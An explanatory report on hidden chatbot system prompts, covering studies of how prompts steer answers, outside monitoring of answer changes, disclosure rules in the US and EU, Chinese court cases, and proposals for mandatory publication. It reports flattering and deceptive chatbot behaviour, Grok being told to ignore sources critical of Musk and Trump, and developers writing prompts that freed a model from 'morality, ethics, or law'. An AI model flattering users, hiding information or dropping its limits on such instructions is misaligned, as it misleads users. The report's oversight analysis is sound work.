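In a follow-up test, Bućan and colleagues wrote four personas that described views on the economy and government but did not mention tradition or social progress. Each model's score on tradition and social progress still varied by 32 to 62 points between personas, and the authoritarian right-wing persona made all seven models traditionalist. This matters for people who read leaked prompts, because a reader who searched that persona's prompt for instructions on social questions would have found none, even though it strongly affected the models' answers to them.

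### Information about the user

A company can also change a chatbot's answers by telling it who the user is, for example by adding details from past conversations to the system prompt. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) compared this with users introducing themselves. They tested a larger and a smaller model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, using 50 demographic descriptions that covered ethnicity, politics, religion, health, union membership, sex and sexuality.

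In the first task, the model wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups for a user from each group. A separate program scored how negative each description was, from 0 to 1. For each group described, the researchers calculated the gap between the highest and lowest scores across audiences. They then compared the average gap when the system prompt identified the user with the average gap when the user did.

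| Company | Extra gap with the system prompt, smaller model | Extra gap with the system prompt, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.227 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 0.335 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Google | 0.062 (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B) | 0.197 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
| OpenAI | −0.003 (GPT-4o mini) | 0.127 (GPT-4o) |

The difference was clear in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's descriptions of centrists. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, the model wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo". For a nationalist, it wrote that they "lack the courage and conviction" to stand up for the nation. When the users stated their politics themselves, the model gave both a mild description of people who take ideas from left and right.

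In the second task, the models ranked four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, such as patients waiting for a transplant or people applying for financial help. The researchers measured agreement between two rankings with a standard score, Kendall's tau:

Agreement = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked four transplant patients A, C, B, D when the system prompt identified the user as Black, and A, B, C, D when the user gave that information. Of the six possible pairs of patients, five kept the same order and one (B and C) switched, so the agreement between the rankings is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. In five of the six models, all except Claude 3.5 Haiku, identifying the user in the system prompt moved the rankings further from those given to an unidentified user than when users identified themselves.

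Neumann and colleagues attribute these differences to where the information appeared, but they also changed the wording. The user's message contained only "I am" followed by the description. The system prompt identified the user and told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". That instruction alone might make a model disparage centrists to a socialist. A cleaner test would use the same wording in both places. The study does show that a short instruction about the user can change both the tone of an answer and a decision about other people. The user would be unlikely to trace either change to a hidden prompt.

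### Watching for changes without a leak

Outsiders who do not know what a chatbot's system prompt contains cannot delete a line from it, but they can check whether the chatbot's answers change over time. Kröger and Barkett propose doing this with Prompt Detective, the statistical test that can also check a leaked prompt. An auditor collects answers on a sensitive subject when a chatbot launches, asks the same questions again later, and tests whether the two batches differ by more than chance. The auditor needs only an ordinary user's access to the model.

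The low error rates in the experiments came from only one simulated later check. Continuous monitoring is harder because false alarms accumulate. At the 5% threshold used in the experiments, an auditor who tested an unchanged chatbot every day for 30 days would have about a 79% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests were independent. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more small changes.

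An alarm also doesn't identify what caused the change. Kröger and Barkett changed only the system prompt and assumed that the underlying model stayed the same. In a real product, retraining, a new search tool or a filter could set off the same alarm. The method also needs answers from before the steering began. If a shop had instructed its chatbot from the first day to avoid mentioning refunds, the auditor would see no change.

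*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) is an example of monitoring on a large scale. Researchers, mainly at MIT and Stanford, asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024. They asked about the candidates and the likely result, and also about subjects that the campaign should not affect, such as the voting process. As in Prompt Detective, they compared the meaning of answers, measuring how far each one was from the average answer to that question.

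Several models' answers changed abruptly. GPT-4o's answers shifted on 2 October, when OpenAI replaced the May version of the model with the August one. Several Claude and GPT models shifted on 3 September, and another shift followed on 24 September. The researchers could not explain either of these September shifts. Most of the changes in wording were slight. Before 3 September, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically said it was impossible to predict the vote accurately, and afterwards it typically apologised and said it could not predict the result. Later that month it began adding that poorer voters might lean Democratic.

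The September shifts were clearer in predictions than in answers about the voting process. The companies may have adjusted how their models handled the election, but factual answers also leave less room for rewording. A change in the researchers' own software is another possible cause, since Anthropic and OpenAI are unlikely to have made separate changes on the same day. The researchers' set-up did affect some results. They cut off answers after 128 tokens, and incomplete answers may explain a mid-October shift in the version of GPT-4o with web search.

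The study could not have detected a change to the prompts of ChatGPT or the Claude app, because the researchers used the companies' developer services and supplied their own system prompt, which asked for answers of 100 words or fewer. They considered testing the public chatbots, but usage limits were too strict, and they would have needed new accounts every day to keep earlier chats from influencing later ones. The project cost about $33,000, plus $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google.

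Monitors can narrow down why a chatbot's answers changed by including unrelated questions, as Cen and colleagues did every week with questions about mathematics and medicine. A new model will often change answers on many subjects, whereas an instruction about one politician should mainly affect answers to questions related to him. The pattern of changes is evidence but not proof, because a company can also train a model or set a filter to treat one subject differently, and the political personas showed that a prompt can affect subjects it never mentions.

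### Using the text and the answers together

A leaked prompt gives a tester a specific line to remove and suggests which questions to ask. Suppose someone leaks Harrow Kitchen's prompt, and the tester runs it on the same model that the shop uses. As before, the model mentions refunds in 22 of 100 conversations with the suspicious line and 84 without it. She then asks the shop's live bot the same question 100 times, and it mentions refunds in 25 of its answers, much like the copy with the line. Something else, such as a filter on mentions of refunds, could produce the same result, but it would have to reduce them by about as much as the leaked line does.

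The leaked text and the bot's answers are stronger evidence together because they can mislead in different ways. If the leaked line were out of date, the live bot would probably mention refunds more often. The copy without the line should also avoid refunds if the cause is the bot's training. The tester still can't be certain, particularly if the live bot uses search results or a customer's history that her copy lacks.

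Timing can add to the evidence. If someone had asked Grok every day in February 2025 who spread the most misinformation, the answers might have changed when the instruction about Musk and Trump appeared and changed back when xAI removed it. It would be hard to attribute both changes to chance or the news. A similar record of ChatGPT's answers would have been less useful for explaining its flattery that April, because OpenAI changed the prompt and the model at almost the same time.

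The comparison can also rule out a prompt as the cause of an answer. If the answers stay the same when the tester removes a line, she should look for another cause, as Willison did when he found no instruction telling Grok 4 to search for Musk's views.

Outsiders can run this comparison only if they have access to the underlying model. Developers can pay to use many of the models behind Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, though not always the exact version in the app. Only Meta can run the comparison for WhatsApp's support bot.

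## What governments already require companies to disclose

Outsiders can test an instruction only after they learn of it, usually through a leak, but a government can demand the text from the company. The US government's rules for buying AI give it this option and mention system prompts explicitly. The EU's code of practice for the most powerful models also has companies send their prompts to a regulator. Neither arrangement gives the public access to the text.

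### Executive Order 14319

President Trump signed the order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It covers only the large language models that federal agencies buy. Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate AI in the private market but must not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. One of his examples was a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including Vikings and the Pope, when users asked for pictures of them.

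Agencies may buy only models that meet two principles:

1. **Truth-seeking.** The model should answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
2. **Ideological neutrality.** The model should be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts them or can readily find out about them.

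The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma, so the idea of neutrality is itself politically contested. But the second principle is also partly a rule about disclosure, because the exception at its end lets a developer build in a political judgment if users can easily discover it. The order also requires the government to let vendors show this openness by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations "or other relevant documentation". Because of the "or", a vendor could offer test results and keep its prompt private.

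The February 2025 instruction for Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump would be hard to reconcile with either principle. Most users had no reason to ask Grok for its prompt, though xAI might have replied that they could readily find the instruction by asking.

### What agencies request from vendors

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies spend money, turned the order into purchasing rules on 11 December 2025. Its director, Russell Vought, signed them as memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies must put the two principles into every new contract for a language model. Where practicable, they should also add the principles to existing contracts, at the latest before extending them. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply the rules there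 too.

The memo divides documents into two tiers. Agencies must always request those in the first tier. They may also request those in the second if the planned use calls for it, and Vought suggested that public-facing chatbots might be such a use.

| What the vendor provides | Must the agency request it? | Would it reveal a line like Grok's? |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Yes | No, it sets rules for customers |
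| Model, system or data cards | Yes | Unlikely, they summarise training, risks and test scores |
| Tutorials and guides for users | Yes | No |
| A way for users to send feedback | Yes | No, but users could report odd answers |
| System prompts | Only if it wants more | Yes, if the copy is complete and current |
| Results of bias tests | Only if it wants more | Perhaps, if a test asked about the right subject |
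| Types of output that filters restrict | Only if it wants more | No, the line was not a filter |
| Changes made by a reseller | Only if it wants more | Yes, if the reseller had added the line |

An agency that requests only the minimum would therefore probably miss such an instruction. The second tier is much more useful because it covers prompts that guide the model's answers, especially where reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. Agencies can also ask about training that affects accuracy and about changes made to satisfy foreign regulators, which can reveal steering that a leaked prompt leaves out.

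Agencies often buy models through resellers or as part of other software. Vought acknowledged that how much agencies can find out in those cases depends on whether the developer is willing to cooperate.

The memo also says that, where practicable, agencies should not compel a vendor to hand over "sensitive technical data, such as specific model weights". Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy. Withholding them protects the developer's most valuable asset. An agency that only wants to read the instructions loses little, since nobody can work out a policy by looking at billions of numbers.

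An agency may have more trouble testing an instruction. The memo lists customisable instructions among the controls an agency can ask about, but describes them as additions to the model's own system prompt. An agency that can only add text cannot delete the vendor's line and compare the answers, so it would have to ask the vendor to run that test or provide a version without the line.

Vendors have a financial reason to cooperate. Agencies should make the disclosure requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the order, the vendor must then pay for removing the model.

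Keeping the disclosed text current is harder, because a company can change a prompt in minutes. Vought told agencies to consider requiring updated documents when a vendor adds new AI features or components, but a vendor may not consider one edited sentence a new feature or component. In July 2025 Grok ran for 16 hours on instructions that were missing from its public prompt. An agency with a copy of the prompt from the day it signed the contract could also have missed those instructions.

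### Who sees the text, and for how long

Vendors give these documents to the agency. Neither the order nor the memo requires the agency to publish them, to tell the public that it asked for a prompt, or to report to OMB how often it did so. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether agencies used the second tier in 2026. Agencies had until 11 March of that year to update their purchasing policies, but they could do so without ever requesting a prompt.

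A journalist could ask for a vendor's prompt under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and a vendor would probably object on that ground. The OpenEvidence lawsuits ended without resolving whether a system prompt can be a trade secret.

The secrecy is also in tension with the neutrality principle, which allows a built-in judgment only if the *end user* can readily discover it. Someone who asks an agency's chatbot about benefits cannot read a prompt in the agency's purchasing files. The order seems to allow this, since it lets vendors comply by disclosing documents and does not require that users receive them.

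The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise. The order has no expiry date, so agencies would still have to buy models that follow the two principles, but they would no longer have the memo's list of what to request.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice or by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to demand information or recall a model were due to begin a year later.

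The code covers system prompts in its rules for models with "systemic risk", a category that includes any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A company that has signed the code sends the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. According to *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026), a brief for the research organisation GovAI, Measure 7.1 requires the report to describe the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, and which topics it should refuse. The report must also include "the system prompt".

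That wording is ambiguous, because a company may run one model with several prompts. Chan argues that the company should submit the prompts for all its own products that use the model, such as its website, mobile app and developer service. He gives the example of Grok 4. In the chat prompt, xAI told the model to take a non-partisan view when users framed a political question to force a partisan answer, but the prompt for outside developers lacked that line. A regulator that had only one of these prompts would misjudge how xAI steered the other product.

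His reading is sensible, since a company that could choose which prompt to submit might pick the blandest. In support, he also cites the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), under which signatories should consider the software around a model when they assess its risks. But this is one researcher's interpretation, not a ruling by the AI Office. The measure also matters to companies that have not signed, because the Commission expects them to explain how their own methods meet the act's requirements, for instance by comparing them with the code.

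Even on Chan's reading, the duty would not cover many of the instructions that have caused trouble. He thinks it probably doesn't apply to the prompts of companies that build on another company's model, so an ordinary shop like Harrow Kitchen would have nothing to submit. The duty is also meant for assessing systemic risks, such as a loss of human control over AI, and a hidden refund policy is not a systemic risk.

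The code might not cover WhatsApp's notes about regulators, because it defines a system prompt as text provided "before a user interaction begins", and the notes were probably instructions injected after that point.

Chan suggests that the AI Office check the prompts companies submit against leaked ones, and he links to Pliny's collection. If a submitted prompt is largely inconsistent with one that outsiders have extracted, the company may not be using the prompt it submitted. The comparison could expose an outdated or sanitised submission, but a mismatch can also have an innocent cause, such as the tool instructions in Claude's leaked prompts.

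The public will not be able to make the same comparison, because Article 78 of the act, which protects trade secrets, requires the AI Office to keep what companies send it confidential. The article also covers the separate documentation described in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025). People in the EU still learn more about Claude's instructions from Anthropic's voluntary release notes than from the EU's rules.

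### State laws on safety frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers must also publish a short report on each new model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses, but the report does not have to include system prompts.

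A framework may mention system prompts, as xAI's do, without revealing what they contain. SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false statements about whether they follow their frameworks. If a company falsely claimed to use a particular safety instruction, its prompt could become evidence, but the law gives the public no right to see it.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, also focus on safety frameworks. Neither is known to require companies to reveal their system prompts. All three laws are mainly about catastrophes, so they barely apply to instructions to flatter users, protect a company's owner or keep quiet about a regulator.

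### A criminal conviction in Shanghai

Prosecutors can use system prompts as evidence even where no law makes companies disclose them. In September 2025 a district court in Shanghai convicted two people behind AlienChat, a companion app, of producing obscene material for profit. The court sentenced one defendant to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. They had launched the app in 2023, using a language model from outside China. By the time of their arrest in April 2024, the app had about 116,000 users, including 24,000 who paid, and had taken in more than 3.6 million yuan (about $520,000), according to Cao (2026), in *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk*.

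The court used the prompts to show intent. The judges quoted phrases that allowed explicit sexual content and told the model it could be "unconstrained by morality, ethics, or law" (Zhang, *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*, 2026). The defendants said they had only wanted livelier and more emotional conversations. But one of their lawyers, Zhou Xiaoyang, confirmed to the South China Morning Post (*Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case*, 2026) that the prompt described explicit sexual content as "expected", which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

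Prosecutors had charged the pair with *disseminating* obscene material, but the court convicted them of *producing* it, largely because they had written and revised prompts to overcome the model's ethical limits. Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, objected that developers provide a tool and at most help users generate such content.

It was harder to prove that the prompts caused the obscene replies. Examiners had sampled 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and classed 3,618 of them (29%), involving 141 of the users, as obscene. These figures don't show how common obscene replies would have been under a neutral prompt. The court found that the model would not have kept producing such content without the repeated changes to its prompt. Zhou replied that the foreign models available at the time tended to produce pornographic answers anyway, and that users had steered the conversations.

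Running the same model with and without the disputed lines could have helped to settle this. Zhou asked the appeal court for an experiment on the link between prompts and output, according to 网易's *大量用户跟AI聊天内容“涉黄”，App开发者、运营者被判刑* (2026), which carried a report from the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily. In May 2026 the court heard an expert it had chosen, mainly on technical matters such as whether the model had obvious defects. There is no report that anyone ran the experiment, and the 2023 model may have been hard to obtain by then.

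In its final judgment on 3 December 2026, the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court changed the offence to producing *and* disseminating obscene material but left both sentences unchanged (刘, 2026, *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, Beijing News). The press has not reported the court's reasons, but the court kept "producing" in the conviction, so it apparently accepted the part of the case that relied most on the prompts.

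A court in Yuyao, in Zhejiang province, reached a similar conclusion about a service that generated sexual chats and pictures. It sentenced six people to terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none of them appealed. 法治日报's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) reports that the defendants had rewritten system prompts to defeat the model's safety limits, set up characters for users to choose from and added an image generator. They pointed out that users picked the characters and typed the requests. The court answered that users could act only within the framework the developers had built, which gave the developers real control over the output.

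Prompts were only one part of that framework, so the Yuyao case shows less than the Shanghai one about what a prompt alone can prove. No company in either case had to reveal its instructions before the police became involved.

| Rule or case | Who discloses | To whom | Are system prompts covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14319 and M-26-04, minimum documents | Vendors of language models to US agencies | The agency | No |
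| Order 14319 and M-26-04, additional documents | The same vendors, including resellers | The agency | Yes, if the agency asks |
| EU code of practice, Measure 7.1 | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | The AI Office, in confidence | Yes, though which prompts is open to interpretation |
| California's SB 53 | Large AI developers | The public | No |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Large AI developers | The public | No such duty known |
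| Shanghai prosecution | No standing duty to disclose | The court, as evidence | Yes, in that case |

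## Whether disclosure should be compulsory

Current rules let some officials see system prompts, but users depend on leaks and whatever companies choose to publish. People who want the law to go further disagree about who should see the prompts and how much a company may withhold. Others want no new disclosure requirement.

### Publishing every prompt

The AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, published *Make The Prompt Public* soon after xAI released Grok's prompts in May 2025. It argues that the prompt is the easiest place to bias a chatbot. A prompt is quick to edit, whereas training takes weeks or months and is poorly suited to "the passing whims of an impulsive CEO". If the public can read every edit, nobody can make one secretly.

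The group found Grok's outbursts about South Africa almost comical. It worries more about subtle steering, such as a chatbot that nudges people towards its owner's opinions or recommends a brand of antidepressant to someone who wants comfort. It urges governments to consider making disclosure mandatory, and argues that a mandate in one large market could make companies transparent everywhere. That would work only if companies used the same prompt everywhere. xAI's template for Grok already includes or omits lines depending on a user's settings, and a company could vary its prompt by country in the same way.

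Even this proposal allows exceptions. If a prompt listed the most dangerous bomb-making techniques so that the model would avoid them, the company could black out the list, explain why, and have outside experts confirm what it contained.

### Showing prompts only to regulators or auditors

Lin and colleagues, who audited the prompts of 88 products, propose keeping system prompts confidential. Developers would submit each prompt to independent auditors before launch, and the auditors would check it against standard criteria for manipulation, conflicts of interest, safety and fairness. A prompt that passed could earn a certificate. If it failed, the developer would get a detailed report and advice on fixing it. The public would learn only which products had certificates.

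This would protect trade secrets and give attackers nothing, and a trained auditor would probably understand a long prompt better than most users. Compulsory audits also have some political support. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill that proposes audits and transparency reports for the developers of the most advanced models. That September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups told the Senate that audits must be mandatory and independent. But their letter was mainly about catastrophic risks, and an auditor looking for those might ignore a line about refunds.

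With only a certificate, users would still not know what a prompt contained. A review before launch would miss later edits, such as the changes that caused Grok's problems in May and July 2025. Users would also have to trust the reviewer. If a federal official had reviewed Grok's February 2025 prompt in confidence, that official would have had to object to an instruction that protected the president.

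### Publishing with redactions

Senator Cynthia Lummis's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, offers AI developers protection from some lawsuits if they publish certain documents. The protection covers an AI product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. It does not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

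One of those documents is the product's "model specification". The bill defines this to include the system prompt, "any other text or images" that the product receives but the user doesn't see, any constitution used in training, and the guidance for people who rate the model's answers. A developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing.

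This definition is broad enough to include injected instructions. But disclosure under the bill is voluntary, since a developer can keep its prompt secret and accept the risk of lawsuits. The bill also gives developers no benefit for publishing the instructions of an ordinary consumer chatbot, such as Grok on X or WhatsApp's support bot.

The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094) would make some disclosure compulsory. Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs introduced it in the US House of Representatives on 26 March 2026. It would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, a year to write rules on what companies must publish and what they must send only to the commission. Beyer said in a statement from Jacobs's office (2026) that the information would help users decide whether to trust a model for a particular purpose.

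The bill does not mention system prompts. Most of its list concerns training data, testing and risks. The closest item is a description of how a company aligns its model with a "model specification", including intended behaviour and guardrails. A company could probably satisfy this by stating general principles. The bill requires the FTC to improve transparency about the "operations" of models, so the FTC might still demand prompts, but it would not have to.

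H.R. 8094 allows redactions for security, public safety and compliance with federal law, and requires a brief justification for each. It has no general exception for trade secrets, although Beyer told Bloomberg Government (*AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, 2026) that he did not want companies to give away their "secret sauce".

Some conservatives also want compulsory publication. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues in *AI Transparency* that the government should not decide where companies set "the ideological dial", but that Americans deserve to know where it is. The institute wants the largest developers to publish a "system specification" covering their objectives, content policies and later training. Although it warns that system prompts can nudge political framing, it does not list them among the specification's contents.

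| Proposal | Does it name system prompts? | Who would see the text? | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Yes | The public, with explained redactions | Proposal |
| Lin and colleagues | Yes | Auditors, while the public sees certificates | Proposal |
| RISE Act | Yes | The public, with justified redactions | Senate committee, June 2026 |
| H.R. 8094 | No | The FTC would decide what to request and publish | House committee, August 2026 |
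| America First Policy Institute | Only as a source of bias | The public would see a broader specification | Proposal |

The stages of the two bills come from *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview*, by the legislative tracker PolicySoup, and from *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first, which looks unlikely. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but that none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

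A week later, four senators from both parties announced another transparency bill, which would have the FTC enforce disclosure by certain AI companies (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 2026). In an earlier letter published by Senator Britt's office, the same four had called model and system cards the closest equivalent to "nutrition labels". Those documents usually summarise a model's risks and test results, so they are unlikely to include an instruction like Grok's.

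### Leaving it to companies

Critics of H.R. 8094 object to compulsory disclosure more broadly. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, told Bloomberg Government that the bill seemed designed to create "further avenues for litigation". Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, said companies might be wary of the agency's rules while critics accuse it of politicisation. The Trump administration has also advised Congress, in its AI framework, to avoid legislation that could hinder the technology.

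The case against compulsory disclosure is stronger for prompts than for test results. A single line is easy to quote out of context, such as the airline's instruction to its chatbot not to discuss the weather. A company that expects hostile readers may steer the model in less visible ways or write vaguer instructions, which could make its chatbot worse. Companies can also gain trust by publishing voluntarily, as Anthropic has tried to do since 2024.

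But a company can stop publishing its prompts at any time. xAI last updated its public prompts in November 2025, and several of its largest competitors had published none by then. AI companies have also become less transparent in general. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that among the six companies scored every year from 2023 to 2025, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places to the bottom two. The ranking covers far more than prompts, but it shows how quickly a company's openness can change.

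Congress could instead require a label on the answer. Representative Magaziner's *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026) would make certain AI tools disclose when a response contains sponsored content. A traveller would then learn while choosing a flight that it was sponsored, without reading a prompt. But the label would not help a customer whose chatbot failed to mention refunds, because that answer would contain no advert.

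### What users say they want

In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 English speakers about system prompts. They explained them with real examples from Anthropic and xAI, then asked what participants wanted to know, when and why. Only 12% had been completely unaware that such instructions existed.

About 68% of participants definitely wanted transparency, and another 21% said it depended on the situation. Many in the second group cared most when a chatbot handled sensitive data, gave legal, medical or financial advice, or refused an innocent request. The most common reason for wanting transparency was trust, which about three-quarters of participants chose. Others wanted to know what the chatbot could do and what it was not allowed to do. One participant suspected that companies "may try to manipulate the AI" for their own benefit.

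About 73% of participants accepted security as a valid argument against publishing prompts, and 57% accepted the potential for misuse as one. Still, more than half saw no reason to hide prompts from them personally.

They agreed much less about what companies should disclose. The complete prompt was the most popular format (27%), followed by a summary of it (23%), but a sample of 109 is too small to show which is more popular. The preferred format also depended on where people wanted the information to appear. Those who wanted it in the settings menu most often chose the full text (47%), while those who wanted it at the start of a new chat most often chose a summary (39%).

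These answers support some kind of disclosure more strongly than a duty to publish every word. About 91% of the participants used AI at least weekly, so they may not represent the wider public. The researchers also acknowledge that they measured stated preferences rather than behaviour. Many people who say in a survey that they want access to a prompt might never open it.

However, a legal duty to disclose does not depend on most people reading the text. A few users found Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump, and the press told everyone else. The better argument for a duty is that users cannot object to a restriction, or choose another product to avoid it, if they cannot find out that it exists. The survey also indicates that many users would like to know, and that a law should probably require both the full text and a readable summary.

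### Security, trade secrets and cost

Publishing a prompt could help an attacker. Someone who knows the exact wording of a safety rule can look for requests it doesn't cover, and knowing how a chatbot uses its tools can help them try to misuse those tools. Neumann and colleagues accept that secrecy can serve legitimate purposes such as preventing such misuse.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or rely on it as a security control. It recommends storing passwords and access keys elsewhere and using separate software to enforce any limit that matters, such as which customer records a chatbot may open. This advice is sound because system prompts are often easy to extract, and a determined attacker is more likely to try than an ordinary customer. Secrecy therefore hides the instructions most reliably from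 ordinary customers, who pose the least danger.

Some risk remains, since publication still saves attackers time, and a few passages, like the imagined list of bomb-making techniques, could be harmful in themselves. This risk justifies redacting such passages but not hiding whole prompts. Anthropic has published its core prompts for more than two years, so it evidently considers the risk tolerable for that text.

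Companies also object that compulsory disclosure would let competitors copy months of work for free. The usual reply is that prompts leak anyway, and that competitors have the skill and motive to extract them. But a company whose prompt leaks may still be able to sue whoever took it, whereas it would have little left to protect if the law made it publish the text.

The commercially valuable parts of a system prompt are often not the ones that matter to users. Much of a long prompt explains how to use tools, and a company could keep a clever search procedure secret without hiding any restriction on what the chatbot tells people. But the law should not exempt all tool instructions. Claude's leaked search instructions included a rule never to admit to copyright infringement, and a blanket exemption would let a company withhold that rule too.

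How hard it is to comply depends on the operator's size. Posting six lines online would take Harrow Kitchen, the invented shop, a few minutes, but recording every edit and justifying redactions would be a real burden. Having to follow different state laws could add to it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 bills on chatbots in state legislatures that year.

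H.R. 8094 offers small businesses a template, expert help and one three-month period without penalties, but its main threshold is badly drafted for protecting them. It covers anyone who provides services from a model with more than 10 million monthly users, and counts the users of every business that relies on the model. Read literally, it could include Harrow Kitchen if the shop rented a popular model. The shop could mostly link to the developer's disclosures, but would have to report any significant adaptation of its own. Counting only the operator's own users would be simpler.

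### What a rule would have to specify

A workable rule might combine publication, narrow redactions and a complete copy for the regulator:

1. **Text.** An operator discloses every instruction that it writes or adopts and that its software sends to the model out of the user's sight. This includes injected instructions, conditional lines and test variants, but not users' own data or ordinary search results.
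2. **Timing.** Its software publishes each version automatically within 24 hours of first use. Old versions stay online with their start and end times.
3. **Redactions.** The operator may withhold dangerous details and genuine trade secrets if it marks and explains each gap. It may not withhold a line that limits what users learn about their rights, money, safety or public affairs.
4. **Records.** The regulator can see the full text, and who approved each change and why.
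5. **Training.** A developer publishes the principles it trains a model to follow, and any deliberate restriction on subjects or viewpoints.
6. **Size.** The full duty applies to operators with more than 10 million monthly users. Smaller ones keep dated copies for two years and give them to a regulator, or to a customer with a relevant complaint.

A disclosure rule has to define the text it covers by what the model receives, because a company can quickly move an instruction from the system prompt to a help page that is also given to the model. The rule has to cover test versions too. Companies often try different versions of a product on different users, and if tests were exempt, a company could give a political instruction to 5% of its users indefinitely and call it a test. The company would have to disclose each version, but not which users received it.

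The 24-hour deadline is strict because prompts change quickly. Neumann and colleagues document edits to the prompt of xAI's "Ask Grok" feature on 9, 12 and 15 July 2025. The RISE Act would give developers 30 days after releasing a new version to update their documents. By then, all of these edits would have been live and some might have been replaced. A deadline alone would let an operator remove an instruction after 23 hours and never disclose it, so the rule has to cover versions no longer in use.

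Publishing a system prompt is of little value if the operator uses a different one. To check, a regulator could require the operator's software to save a fingerprint of every block of instructions it sends to the model. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the text, and it changes if a single character does. An auditor could then pick replies at random and compare the fingerprints saved for them with those of the published instructions, without reading users' messages.

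The number of replies needed depends on how often the undisclosed text appears. If it affects a share *p* of replies and the auditor checks *n* of them, then:

Chance of finding it = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An auditor who checks 300 replies at random has a 95% chance of catching an instruction that affects one reply in 100, but only a 26% chance if it affects one in 1,000. A note that reaches the model only when users ask about deleting an account could be that rare, so the auditor should also choose some replies by subject.

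The software must record the fingerprint at the last step before the text reaches the model. A record made earlier could have missed the old instructions that, according to xAI, its software added to Grok's prompt in July 2025. A dishonest operator could also leave a block of text out of its records, so auditors would need to inspect the software. They could use statistical tests of the chatbot's answers as a further check.

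Penalties for lying would help too. The AI Futures Project argues that regulators, investors, journalists and consumers punish explicit lies more harshly than silence, and that a well-protected employee could expose a secret set of instructions. In *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, Anthropic proposes making it illegal for an AI developer to lie about whether it follows its safety framework, so that existing whistleblower protections would apply. Lawmakers could extend this approach to published prompts.

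The hardest problem with compulsory disclosure is that companies may respond by moving their steering into training. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this and wants companies to publish the document that sets out a model's intended values. The RISE Act would also cover the guidance for human raters. Neither proposal would reveal an effect of training that nobody wrote down. For example, OpenAI blamed ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 on a reward signal based partly on users' ratings, but a document about the model's values would probably have listed honesty.

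The rule would still make hidden steering harder. Retraining is slower than editing a prompt, involves more people who might object, and is hard to limit to one subject. But a company with a long-term plan could accept those drawbacks, so regulators would also have to test the models' output.

### The draft rule applied to Grok and WhatsApp

| Episode | What the rule would have made public | Would it have helped? |
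|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025: ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump | The instruction and the dates of its use | Somewhat, since users found it anyway |
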